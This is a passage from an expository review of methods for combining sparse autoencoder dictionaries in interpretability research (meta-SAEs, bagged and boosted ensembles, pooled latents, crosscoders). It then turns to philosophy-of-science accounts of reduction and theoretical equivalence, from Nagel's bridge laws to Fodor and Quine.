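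Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and 100 million tokens. He measured how far pairs of latents fire together more or less often than chance, using the absolute value of a correlation called the phi coefficient, averaged over all pairs. He also scored explanations of the latents on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows his results for $\sigma^2 = 1$, relative to an SAE trained alone:

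| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

The middle setting was the best of the nine that Levinson tried. It also raised the average explanation score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

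These gains are uncertain. Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with the penalty weight, but the strongest penalty increased co-occurrence at all three values of $\sigma^2$. The baseline may also have been unusually high. Its average co-occurrence was 0.00227, while four other SAEs trained alone averaged 0.00215. The best joint SAE's average works out to about 0.00210, only about 2% below those four, unless Levinson measured them differently. Explanation scores also rose only slightly, with 51.6% of matched pairs improving.

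Co-occurrence is a doubtful measure of atomicity, because latents that co-occur less are not always simpler. In the coloured-shape data, the average absolute phi coefficient is 0.2 for the six simple latents and 0.125 for the nine combinations, because mutual exclusion produces a larger coefficient between two colours than between two rarer combinations. The measure would therefore rank the dictionary of combinations as more atomic. This effect should matter less in a large dictionary, which has many more unrelated pairs.

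Levinson's examples involve a different kind of mixture from the Einstein latent, which combines several things at once. The SAE trained alone had one latent for the word "too", which fired for one of two meanings at a time. The joint SAE had separate latents for excess ("too hot") and "also" ("me too"). The explanations for these two latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, both lower than the original latent's 0.727.

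The evidence on Gemma 2 9B is weaker. The SAEs had not finished training when Levinson compared settings, and changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. Explanation scores rose by 8.6% with the setting that had worked best on GPT-2, but none of the other five settings showed a clear gain, and the test covered only about 1,000 latents per setting. Levinson suggests that stronger penalties fail because they force directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data, as we would expect if some features, like the days of the week, belong close together.

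## Combining several dictionaries into one

Matching, stitching and meta-dictionaries are ways to find relations between the latents of different dictionaries. An ensemble doesn't need these relations, because it combines the dictionaries' reconstructions whether or not their latents correspond. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) adapts two ensemble methods from supervised learning, bagging and boosting.

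### Adding reconstructions joins the dictionaries

Suppose SAE $j$ reconstructs an activation as $\hat{x}^{(j)} = b^{(j)} + D^{(j)} f^{(j)}(x)$, where the columns of $D^{(j)}$ are its decoder directions. An ensemble of $J$ SAEs gives each reconstruction a weight $\alpha_j$ and adds them up. Gadgil and colleagues prove that this is the same as placing the dictionaries side by side and weighting the codes:

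$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \hat{x}^{(j)} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j b^{(j)} + \big[\,D^{(1)} \cdots D^{(J)}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix}\alpha_1 f^{(1)}(x)\\ \vdots\\ \alpha_J f^{(J)}(x)\end{bmatrix}$$

The proof only rearranges a sum, because every decoder is linear. The weights go into the codes so that the decoder directions keep their length of 1.

Two dictionaries with one latent each are enough to show this. Let the activation for a blue square be $(1, 1)$, where the first number measures blue and the second measures square. The first dictionary has only a "blue" latent, with direction $(1, 0)$, and the second has only a "square" latent, with direction $(0, 1)$. Both latents have a code of 1. If each dictionary gets a weight of one half, the ensemble's reconstruction is

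$$\tfrac12(1,0) + \tfrac12(0,1) = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\end{bmatrix} = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big)$$

The combined dictionary has two latents, which keep their original directions but have half their original codes. If the weights were 1 instead, the sum would be $(1, 1)$, a perfect reconstruction.

However, weights of 1 can count a feature twice. If both dictionaries had only a "blue" latent, the sum would be $(2, 0)$, and the squared error would be 2, compared with 1 for either dictionary alone. Stitching has the same problem when a new latent duplicates an old one. Bagging avoids double counting by scaling the codes down, and boosting avoids it by training each SAE only on what the earlier ones missed.

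### Parallel runs and sequential runs

Naive bagging trains $J$ SAEs with different seeds in parallel and averages their reconstructions, giving each a weight of $1/J$. Ordinary bagging also gives each model its own random sample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues call their version naive because it omits this sampling. They omitted it to isolate the effect of the seed and to avoid storing many versions of a very large dataset.

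Averaging reduces only one part of the error. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average reconstruction of an activation $x$ over all possible seeds. The bias is the squared distance from $x$ to $\bar{x}$, and the variance $V$ is the average squared distance from a single run's reconstruction to $\bar{x}$. For $J$ independent runs, the expected error is

$$\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{J}$$

More runs therefore shrink the variance but leave the bias unchanged. Suppose half of all seeds give a dictionary with only "blue" and the other half give one with only "square". A single run has an error of 1 on the blue square. The average over seeds is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the bias and the variance are both 0.5. Two bagged runs have an expected error of 0.75, and adding more runs cannot bring the expected error below 0.5.

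Boosting trains the SAEs one after another. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, and each later SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by those before it. The ensemble adds all the reconstructions with weights of 1. For example, if the first SAE has only a "blue" feature, its error on a blue square is the "square" direction, and a second SAE that learns this direction brings the error to zero.

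Boosting reduces bias, which bagging cannot do. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the bias stays below a fixed bound as the number of SAEs grows, assuming that the ensemble fits its training data closely and does almost as well on new data. They call the result unsurprising given these assumptions, so the evidence for boosting is mainly experimental.

In a boosted ensemble, a latent in a later SAE responds to the error left by the earlier SAEs, not to the activation itself. Its code depends on all of those SAEs, so the latent cannot be moved to another dictionary without them. In a bagged ensemble, a latent keeps the code it had in its original SAE, apart from the factor of $1/J$.

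### Eight small dictionaries or one large one

Gadgil and colleagues compared ensembles of eight SAEs with one expanded SAE that had as many latents as all eight together. They used three language models and a different type of SAE for each: ReLU for GELU-1L, a model with a single layer, TopK for Pythia 160M, and JumpReLU for Gemma 2 2B. Each small SAE had about 16,000 latents and trained on 800 million tokens. The table shows averages over five repetitions:

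| | Single SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Explained variance, Pythia 160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Stability, GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Stability, Pythia 160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

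Boosting explained the most variance on every model, while bagging did better than the expanded SAE only on Gemma. On Gemma, the mean squared error fell from 717 for a single SAE to 234 for eight bagged ones. By the formula for the expected error, this implies that about 77% of a single SAE's error came from variance between seeds. The same calculation gives 29% for Pythia and 18% for GELU-1L, so bagging could remove a much smaller share of the error on those models, which helps explain its weaker results there. Even on Gemma, an unlimited number of bagged SAEs would have an error of about 165, whereas eight boosted ones reached 47.

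These reconstructions use many active latents. Each Pythia SAE allows 128 per token, so eight of them allow 1,024. The activation itself has only 768 dimensions, so a description with 1,024 active latents is no longer usefully sparse. Gadgil and colleagues matched the expanded SAE to the boosted ensemble's number of active latents, so that comparison is fair. They couldn't get the expanded SAE to use as many active latents as the bagged ensemble, even with a very small sparsity penalty, so bagging's advantage on Gemma may partly come from its additional active latents.

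Individual latents in an ensemble are about as easy to explain as those in a single SAE. Automatic explanations on Gemma scored 0.803 for the single SAE, 0.799 for the bagged ensemble and 0.814 for the boosted one. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that the total number of active latents is a poor guide to how interpretable an ensemble is. This is reasonable for labelling latents one at a time, but explaining a single activation means reading several times as many labels.

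The later SAEs in a boosted ensemble tend to learn narrower features. On Pythia, one latent in the first SAE responded to programming words in general, while one in the last SAE responded to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Boosting also takes the longest to train. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, training for Gemma took about 11 hours for a single SAE, 60 for the expanded one, 89 for bagging and 125 for boosting. Bagging can spread its runs over several GPUs, but boosting has to train its SAEs one after another.

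### Duplicates that survive ablation

SAEs trained with different seeds learn many of the same features, so a bagged ensemble contains many near-copies of the same latents. If all eight SAEs have a latent for a feature, ablating one of these latents removes only 12.5% of that feature from the reconstruction, because the ensemble averages the SAEs' outputs.

Gadgil and colleagues saw the likely effect of this when they tried to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could rely on gender. They then ablated the 20 latents most associated with gender, retrained the classifier, and tested it on balanced biographies. A score of 0 means the ablation didn't improve accuracy, and 1 means the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced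 data.

On Pythia 70M, the bagged ensemble scored 0.021, compared with 0.039 for a single SAE, 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.066 for boosting. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the bagged ensemble had more than 20 similar latents for gender, so the ablation did not remove them all. Bagging also scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on the three other pairs of professions.

The loss did not occur on every model. On Pythia 160M, bagging did better than a single SAE for all four pairs of professions (0.700 against 0.626 for professors and nurses), and the results on Gemma were mixed. Bagging lost more consistently on Targeted Probe Perturbation, an ablation benchmark, where it scored 0.016 on both Pythia 160M and Gemma, compared with 0.264 and 0.096 for single SAEs. Although Chanin found this benchmark unreliable, we would expect a large drop if each ablation removed only a fraction of a feature.

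Redundancy also appears in a test of concept detection that involves no ablation. Gadgil and colleagues chose the latents that best separated texts with a given property from texts without it, and trained a simple classifier on their activations. On Pythia 70M, the bagged ensemble identified programming languages with an accuracy of 0.715 using one latent, about the same as a single SAE (0.711). With five latents, the single SAE reached 0.805, the boosted ensemble 0.795, and the bagged ensemble only 0.728. The bagged ensemble's five best latents were probably near-copies, so the last four added little.

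### What the stability score measures

Gadgil and colleagues repeated each experiment five times to measure stability. For every latent in one repetition, they took its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the other four, and averaged the results. This score favors bagging. Every latent in a bagged ensemble comes from an ordinary SAE, so bagging cannot make any of them more reproducible. But a latent from a single SAE is compared with latents from only four other SAEs, while a latent from a bagged ensemble is compared with latents from 32. More candidates can only raise the highest cosine, which is enough to explain an increase like that from 0.581 to 0.633 on Gemma.

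The boosted ensemble also has eight times as many candidates as a single SAE, yet its score is almost the same (0.583 on Gemma). The latents in its later SAEs therefore probably recur less often than those in the first.

The expanded SAE scores only 0.268 even though it has as many candidates as the ensembles, which is good evidence that its latents are less reproducible. Width may not be the only reason, because the expanded SAE also has more active latents per input than a single small SAE, and Lim and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as that number rose. The result favours several small SAEs over this large one, but a single small SAE has most of the same advantage.

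The score also ignores codes and does not penalise duplicates. An ensemble of thousands of copies of one very stable latent would score close to 1, although it could describe only one direction. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter measures. It matches latents one to one, compares codes as well as directions, and reports the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicates. In its experiments on artificial data, dictionaries that agreed across seeds were usually close to the true one, with a correlation between agreement and recovery of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. Agreement can be evidence that a dictionary is right when it is measured this way, but not when it comes from having more candidates.

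### Pooling latents and removing near-duplicates

Gerasimov and colleagues combine training runs into a dictionary of ordinary size. Their method has four steps:

1. Go through the latents of several SAEs with different seeds, one at a time. Keep a latent only if its decoder cosine with every latent kept so far is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each kept latent's reappearance probability from the SAEs in the pool.
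3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

On GPT-2, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This required only a modest number of source SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead started an SAE from the least recurrent latents, it did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens.

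The pooled dictionary also kept most of its usefulness on benchmarks. Accuracy at detecting concepts with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores fell slightly on spurious-correlation removal, from 0.269 to 0.258, and on Targeted Probe Perturbation, from 0.107 to 0.090. Unlike bagging, pooling removes duplicate latents before any latent is ablated.

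The brief training partly undoes the selection. In one example, every chosen latent started with a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, but some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. They also point out that the method needs several finished SAEs, so it doesn't show that a single run could be equally stable without losing reconstruction accuracy.

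The selection leaves out latents that appear with only a few seeds. In GPT-2, many of these respond to word fragments, and losing them does little harm. But the same rule would probably discard the zinc-binding latents in the protein model Boltz-1, which seem to capture real patterns even though they did not appear with other seeds. Recurrence measures how reliably training finds a feature, so selecting for it can exclude real features that training rarely finds.

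Removing near-duplicates can also discard latents that are not copies. Suppose one SAE has the six simple latents for coloured shapes and another has the nine combinations. Each combination, such as "blue square", has a cosine of 0.71 with the latents for its colour and its shape, just above the threshold. Whichever set enters the pool first therefore excludes all of the other set, so the order of the source SAEs determines which description ends up in the finished dictionary.

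### Training one code for several models or layers

Ensembles and pools combine separately trained SAEs. Another option is to train several sets of activations to share one code, so that no matching is needed afterwards. Researchers have mainly used this to compare layers or whole models, where separate SAEs would differ for reasons besides the seed.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, reads activations $x^l$ from several layers $l$, computes one code per latent, and uses it to reconstruct every layer:

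$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E^l x^l + \beta\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = D^l f(x) + b^l$$

Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer but only one code, so it can match features that fire on the same inputs in two layers even if their directions differ. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, so matching by the cosine similarity of decoder directions would miss some of these correspondences.

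In an 18-layer model, one crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, because it didn't need a separate copy of a feature for each layer. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues say that clustering the latents of separate SAEs might achieve the same result in theory, but that randomness in training makes this difficult in practice.

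Universal SAEs extend the idea to different models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one on the vision models DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each step, they encoded a batch of images with one randomly chosen model's encoder and used the codes to reconstruct the activations of all three models. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often in every model.

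Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the universal SAE's decoder directions one to one with those of an SAE trained on each model alone. Only 23% to 38% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two SAEs trained separately on the same model with different random seeds would also differ, so the seed could account for some of the mismatch.

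Joint training can make models look more alike than they are. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each. During training, all four models had to use the same active latents, which were selected using all the models together half of the time and using one randomly picked model the other half. Both rules force the models to agree, so the paper also tested them with latents selected separately for each model, as in normal use. On average, all four models then shared 59 of 128 active latents, and the correlation between their codes was 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

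The shared dictionary was almost as accurate as separate SAEs, keeping 96.6% of their explained variance. But the models did not necessarily use a shared latent in the same way. Scores for how clearly a label described a latent's activity correlated at about 0.93 between models, while scores for the latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48.

The training objective also affects which latents count as shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) that standard crosscoders favour shared latents over exclusive ones, because a latent that reduces the error for two models at once lowers the loss more. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes a variant that designates some latents as shared in advance and gives them only 10% to 20% of the sparsity penalty on the others.

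The opposite error also occurs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues report in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that in crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, most latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model showed signs of not being specific to it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

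A good shared dictionary is evidence that one set of latents can describe several models almost as well as separate sets. It is weaker evidence that separately trained dictionaries can be reconciled, because joint training does not involve reconciling existing dictionaries.

### Merging two descriptions without translating them

Averaging the two coloured-shape dictionaries shows how merging differs from translating. On a blue square, the six-latent dictionary has codes of 1 for "blue" and "square", and the nine-latent one has a code of $\sqrt2$ for "blue square". The ensemble halves all three:

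$$\tfrac12\, d_{\text{blue}} + \tfrac12\, d_{\text{square}} + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\, d_{\text{blue square}} = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

The ensemble reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it contains two descriptions of it, one as "blue" plus "square" and one as the single unit "blue square". A translation would connect them, for instance with a rule that computes the code of "blue square" from the codes of "blue" and "square". The ensemble has no such rule and doesn't need one for reconstruction. If we ablate "blue", half of the blue remains in the activation, because the "blue square" latent still supplies it.

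Averaging can also hide a disagreement between the dictionaries. Only the six simple latents can exactly reconstruct a patch of blue with no shape. The nine combinations can at best produce three quarters of the blue plus a quarter of each shape, an error of a quarter of the input's squared length. Averaging the two reconstructions reduces the error to a sixteenth, which is small even though one dictionary adds three shapes that are not there. Because an ensemble keeps both dictionaries intact, the problem can still be found by comparing their reconstructions.

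## What it takes to reduce one description to another

Philosophers of science have studied translation between descriptions mostly by asking when one scientific theory reduces to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things a reduction might show: that one theory's language can express everything the other states, that one theory's laws follow from the other's, or that one theory explains every observation the other explains. The usual test case is temperature, which the kinetic theory of gases connects to the energy of moving molecules.

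### Deriving a law about temperature from a theory without temperature

In *The Structure of Science*, Nagel (1961) treats reduction as a kind of explanation in which a theory from one area accounts for the laws of another. Some reductions are straightforward because both theories use the same terms. Reducing Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics, for example, requires no new concept to connect them. Temperature is harder to reduce to mechanics because the basic laws of mechanics don't contain that term, so no statement about temperature can follow from them alone.

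Nagel describes someone who has learned to measure temperature with a mercury thermometer and later reads that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Most people who say that a glass of milk is at 10 °C know nothing about molecules, so it is puzzling how they could have been talking about molecular energy all along.

It helps to see how the derivation works. Its target is the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure $p$, volume $V$ and absolute temperature $T$ of a gas with $n$ molecules:

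$$pV = nkT$$

Here $k$ is a constant that depends on the temperature scale. The kinetic theory assumes that the gas consists of tiny elastic particles that obey Newton's laws. Suppose the gas fills a cube with sides of length $L$. A molecule of mass $m$ that hits a wall at speed $v_x$ bounces back at the same speed, which transfers a momentum of $2mv_x$ to the wall, and it returns after a time of $2L/v_x$. Its average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up the forces of all $n$ molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure:

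$$p = \frac{nm}{V}\langle v_x^2\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. If the molecules favour no direction, $\langle v_x^2\rangle$ is a third of the average squared speed $\langle v^2\rangle$. Since the kinetic energy of a molecule is $E = \tfrac12 mv^2$, we get

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3}\,n\,\langle E\rangle$$

There is still no temperature in this equation. But it turns into the Boyle-Charles law if we add one more statement:

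$$T = \frac{2}{3k}\,\langle E\rangle$$

This is a bridge law, a statement that links a term of one theory to the terms of another. Nagel requires, for a reduction like this one, that bridge laws connect every term of the reduced theory that the reducing theory lacks (connectability), and that the laws of the reduced theory then follow logically (derivability).

We found this bridge law by comparing two equations and adding whatever would make them agree, so the derivation proves little unless the law has other support. Tešić gives an independent argument for it in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. Suppose a movable piston separates two gases. It shifts until the pressures on both sides are equal, but molecules keep it jiggling, which passes energy from one gas to the other until their mean kinetic energies are equal too. Two bodies in contact also end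 up at the same temperature, so temperature and mean kinetic energy become equal together. The bridge law also makes predictions that the gas law alone does not. For example, an argon atom is ten times as heavy as a helium atom, so at the same temperature helium atoms should typically move about 3.2 times as fast.

Nagel holds that a science's terms keep the meanings its own procedures give them, whether or not the science is reduced to another. This resolves the puzzle about milk, because people who talk about its temperature mean what a thermometer measures. The bridge law is a discovery about that quantity, not a definition of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* adds that, for Nagel, the bridge laws of any non-trivial reduction are hypotheses that evidence can confirm or refute.

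Nagel also requires both sciences to state their assumptions explicitly, in terms with fixed meanings. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a reduction has succeeded. He concedes that few working sciences, if any, fully meet this standard, and he treats it as an ideal.

### When the old law comes out slightly wrong

The gas law follows exactly, but many other laws do not. Galileo's law gives a falling body the same acceleration at every height, whereas in Newton's theory the acceleration decreases with distance from the Earth's centre. The difference is about 0.003% at a height of 100 metres and 3% at 100 kilometres. The two contradict each other, so Galileo's law cannot strictly follow from Newton's theory. Nagel replied in 1970 that the assumptions used in a derivation may include approximations.

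Kenneth Schaffner had proposed a more explicit solution in 1967: derive a corrected version of the old law. The corrected version should predict more accurately in almost all cases, show where the old law went wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and bear a "strong analogy" to the old law. In the corrected law for falling bodies, acceleration decreases with height, and the formula shows that the change is too small to notice when dropping things from a tower.

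Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a refined version of this model as the right analysis of reduction between theories. Tešić sets it out in three steps, which the gas example follows closely:

1. Add assumptions about the particular system to the reducing theory and derive a special version of its laws. For the gas, the assumptions include elastic molecules with no preferred direction, and the result is the equation for $pV$ in terms of $\langle E\rangle$.
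2. Use bridge laws to replace the terms of the reducing theory. Replacing mean kinetic energy with temperature gives $pV = nkT$.
3. Show that the result is strongly analogous to the original law. For the gas, the two are identical.

Two restrictions keep the model from making reduction too easy. The reduced theory must not follow from the added assumptions alone, or we could assume the gas law and then "derive" it. The assumptions must also use concepts from the reducing theory. The model allows partial reductions, in which only some terms have links and only the laws that follow from those links count as reduced.

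Critics object that "strong analogy" is too vague. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues respond that the derived law must share all the essential terms of the original and be at least as empirically adequate. This excludes bad corrections but doesn't limit how far the derived law may differ from the original. A numerical bound would, such as the statement that Galileo's constant acceleration is correct to within 0.1% at heights of up to about 3 kilometres.

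On this model, a bridge law can simply correlate temperature with mean kinetic energy rather than identify them, although without an identity the reduction cannot shorten the list of things that exist. The main aims of a reduction are to show that the two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one support the other. Tešić finds faults in Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues' original probabilistic model of this support, but argues that slight changes fix them. Van Basshuysen (2014), in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*, suggests judging a proposed reduction by how much better the two theories fit together afterwards, though he notes that every proposed measure of coherence has counterexamples.

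### Explaining the same observations without any links

In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed an account of reduction without bridge laws. On their account, one theory reduces another, relative to a body of observations, if the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks, and the reducing theory explains every observation that the reduced theory explains and is at least as well systematised. The kinetic theory could then reduce thermodynamics by explaining every thermometer and pressure gauge reading, and nobody would need to find a molecular counterpart for temperature.

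A well-systematised theory predicts a wide range of phenomena from little data. Jacquette points out that this does not simply mean having fewer theoretical terms. But Kemeny and Oppenheim never clearly defined the idea, according to *On the concept of systematization in the Kemeny-Oppenheim approach to intertheoretical reduction* (2024), and small differences in wording have large effects. If the reducing theory only has to be "at least as well systematised" as the other, two theories with different vocabularies that explain the same observations equally well reduce each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes the condition as greater systematic power, which rules this out.

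The account is also too weak for many purposes, because without a link between the theories, we cannot use the new one to explain why the old one worked or to justify continuing to use it. The account does fit cases in which scientists abandoned the old theory. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained the same observations without phlogiston, which does not exist. Two theories can therefore explain the same observations but disagree about what causes them.

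### Physicists and philosophers reduce in opposite directions

Philosophers usually say that an older or less fundamental theory reduces to a newer or more fundamental one, as thermodynamics does to statistical mechanics. Physicists often say that the newer theory reduces to the older one under certain conditions, as special relativity does to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that these are two different relations with different purposes. The philosophers' relation suits theories that describe the same things at different levels, and is used for explanation. The physicists' relation suits a theory and its successor, where it helps scientists construct the new theory and shows why the old one was successful.

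The momentum of a body with mass $m_0$ and speed $v$ is a simple example. In special relativity, with $c$ as the speed of light, it is

$$\frac{m_0 v}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} = m_0 v\left(1 + \frac12\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \frac38\frac{v^4}{c^4} + \dots\right)$$

Newtonian mechanics keeps only the $m_0 v$ term of relativistic momentum, and the remaining terms give the size of the error. Newton's value is 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 13% too low at half. Nickles suggested that such limits can sometimes replace Schaffner's vague analogy. Replacing it this way would combine the two relations in a single reduction.

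But a limit has to make physical sense. Real bodies can move slowly, whereas letting a constant of nature go to zero may produce a theory that describes nothing real. Robert Batterman argues that reduction fails when behaviour changes abruptly at the limit. In thermodynamics, a certain quantity jumps when a liquid boils, but in statistical mechanics that quantity changes smoothly for any finite number of molecules and jumps only when the number is infinite. Many philosophers reply that the change is already nearly a jump in large finite systems, so the infinite limit is just a convenient approximation.

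### Do the words still mean the same thing?

Paul Feyerabend objected to bridge laws in 1962, arguing that a scientific term, even one for something we observe, gets its meaning from the theory it belongs to. "Temperature" in thermodynamics would then have no equivalent in the kinetic theory, and a derivation that seemed to recover the old law would produce a different law in the same words.

Nagel criticised this thesis in 1970, and his earlier view of bridge laws contains part of an answer to it. A bridge law states that two quantities vary together, which we can test by measuring them separately. The terms it connects don't need to have the same meaning.

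Feyerabend's objection also conflicts with another of his criticisms, that reductions fail because the old theory contradicts the new one. Galileo's and Newton's laws of falling bodies contradict each other only if "acceleration" means the same in both theories. If every term changed its meaning, the two laws would be about different things and could both be true. The objection is more convincing as a warning about individual terms, to check that the quantity a proposed bridge law links is the one the old theory was about.

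### One term with an open-ended list of counterparts

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, raises a different problem, which is that a term may have no single counterpart. His example is Gresham's law in economics, the rule that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, and Fodor accepts that every one of them is a physical event. But some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A bridge to physics would need a long "either-or":

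$$x \text{ is a monetary exchange} \iff P_1(x) \text{ or } P_2(x) \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } P_n(x)$$

Each $P_i$ is a physical description of one form of exchange. Fodor allows that such a list could be true of all the exchanges that ever take place, but he denies that it could be a law. A law would have to cover every possible form of money, including forms that nobody has invented, and the physical descriptions have nothing in common that would let us work out the next item. Only checking the cases one by one could convince us that the list was complete.

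Joining laws with "or" does not solve the problem either. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But Fodor does not think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

He concludes that the main purpose of reduction, which philosophers have misunderstood, is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events obey the laws of economics or psychology. These mechanisms can differ from case to case, which also explains why the laws have exceptions. For example, Gresham's law fails for a form of money whose physical make-up does not lead to the usual effect, although no law of physics fails.

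The problem arises for temperature too. The bridge law $T = 2\langle E\rangle/3k$ applies to ideal gases, but thermal radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Needham (2010) argues that even the temperature of a gas cannot be reduced to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

One response is to accept a separate bridge law for each kind of system. In *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom argue that such local reductions do not by themselves reduce a theory, and they combine local reductions with Nagel's approach. One difficulty is that separate bridge laws for iron and water would not explain why a hot iron rod placed in a bucket of cold water reaches the same temperature as the water.

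Another response is to look for a more general counterpart. Statistical mechanics also defines temperature by how much a system's entropy, a measure of the number of ways its parts can be arranged, changes when it gains energy. This definition covers gases, solids and radiation, so a single counterpart can replace the list. But the search may not always succeed, and Fodor thinks a physical counterpart for money would be a coincidence "on a cosmic scale".

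In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober denies that having many counterparts rules out reduction, and argues that one premise of this objection supports a form of reductionism. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also deny that the objection defeats Nagel's model.

A new case that doesn't fit can show that a short list fixed beforehand is wrong, but if we may add an item for every new case, no case can count against the list, so it predicts nothing.

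### Equivalence requires a translation in both directions

A reduction does not have to be reversible. We can derive the gas law from the kinetic theory, but not the reverse. Similarly, we can calculate molecules' mean energy from their individual energies, but not the reverse, because two molecules with energies of 1 and 3 have the same mean as two with energies of 2 each. Two theories are equivalent only if we can translate each into the other without losing information.

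Logicians call two theories logically equivalent if they have the same consequences, which is possible only when both use the same vocabulary. In 1970 Clark Glymour introduced philosophers of science to a more flexible standard, definitional equivalence. Two theories meet it if each can define all the other's terms and they become logically equivalent once we add the definitions.

Consider two theories of order. One uses "less than" and has two axioms: nothing is less than itself, and if $x < y$ and $y < z$, then $x < z$. The other uses "less than or equal to" and has three axioms: $x \le x$; if $x \le y$ and $y \le x$, then $x = y$; and if $x \le y$ and $y \le z$, then $x \le z$. Each theory can define the other's term:

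$$x \le y \iff (x < y \text{ or } x = y), \qquad x < y \iff (x \le y \text{ and } x \ne y)$$

To check that nothing is lost, we can translate "$x < y$" into the other theory and back. The result is "($x < y$ or $x = y$) and $x \ne y$", which is equivalent to "$x < y$" because nothing is less than itself. The round trip from "$x \le y$" works the same way. The two theories differ in vocabulary and number of axioms, but they describe the same structures.

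In 1975, W. V. Quine proposed a simpler standard, under which two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and we can reinterpret the terms of one so that it becomes logically equivalent to the other. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that the reinterpretation part of this standard is too permissive. One of their counterexamples works with any two properties, such as being round and being red. Suppose theory A is that exactly one thing exists and it is round and red, while theory B is only that exactly one thing exists and it is round. If we reinterpret "round" in B as "round and red", B turns into A. But without that reinterpretation, B leaves open whether the thing is red, so it can hardly be the same theory as A.

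Quine's other requirement, empirical equivalence, would separate A from B, because anyone could see whether the thing is red. It would not separate them if the two properties were unobservable.

Quine's standard can also hold in only one direction. Suppose one theory has two names and a single axiom, that both names refer to the same thing. A second theory has no names and no axioms. We can reinterpret the names in the first theory so that its axiom becomes trivially true, which makes the first theory equivalent to the second. The second theory has nothing to reinterpret, so we can never produce the axiom from it.

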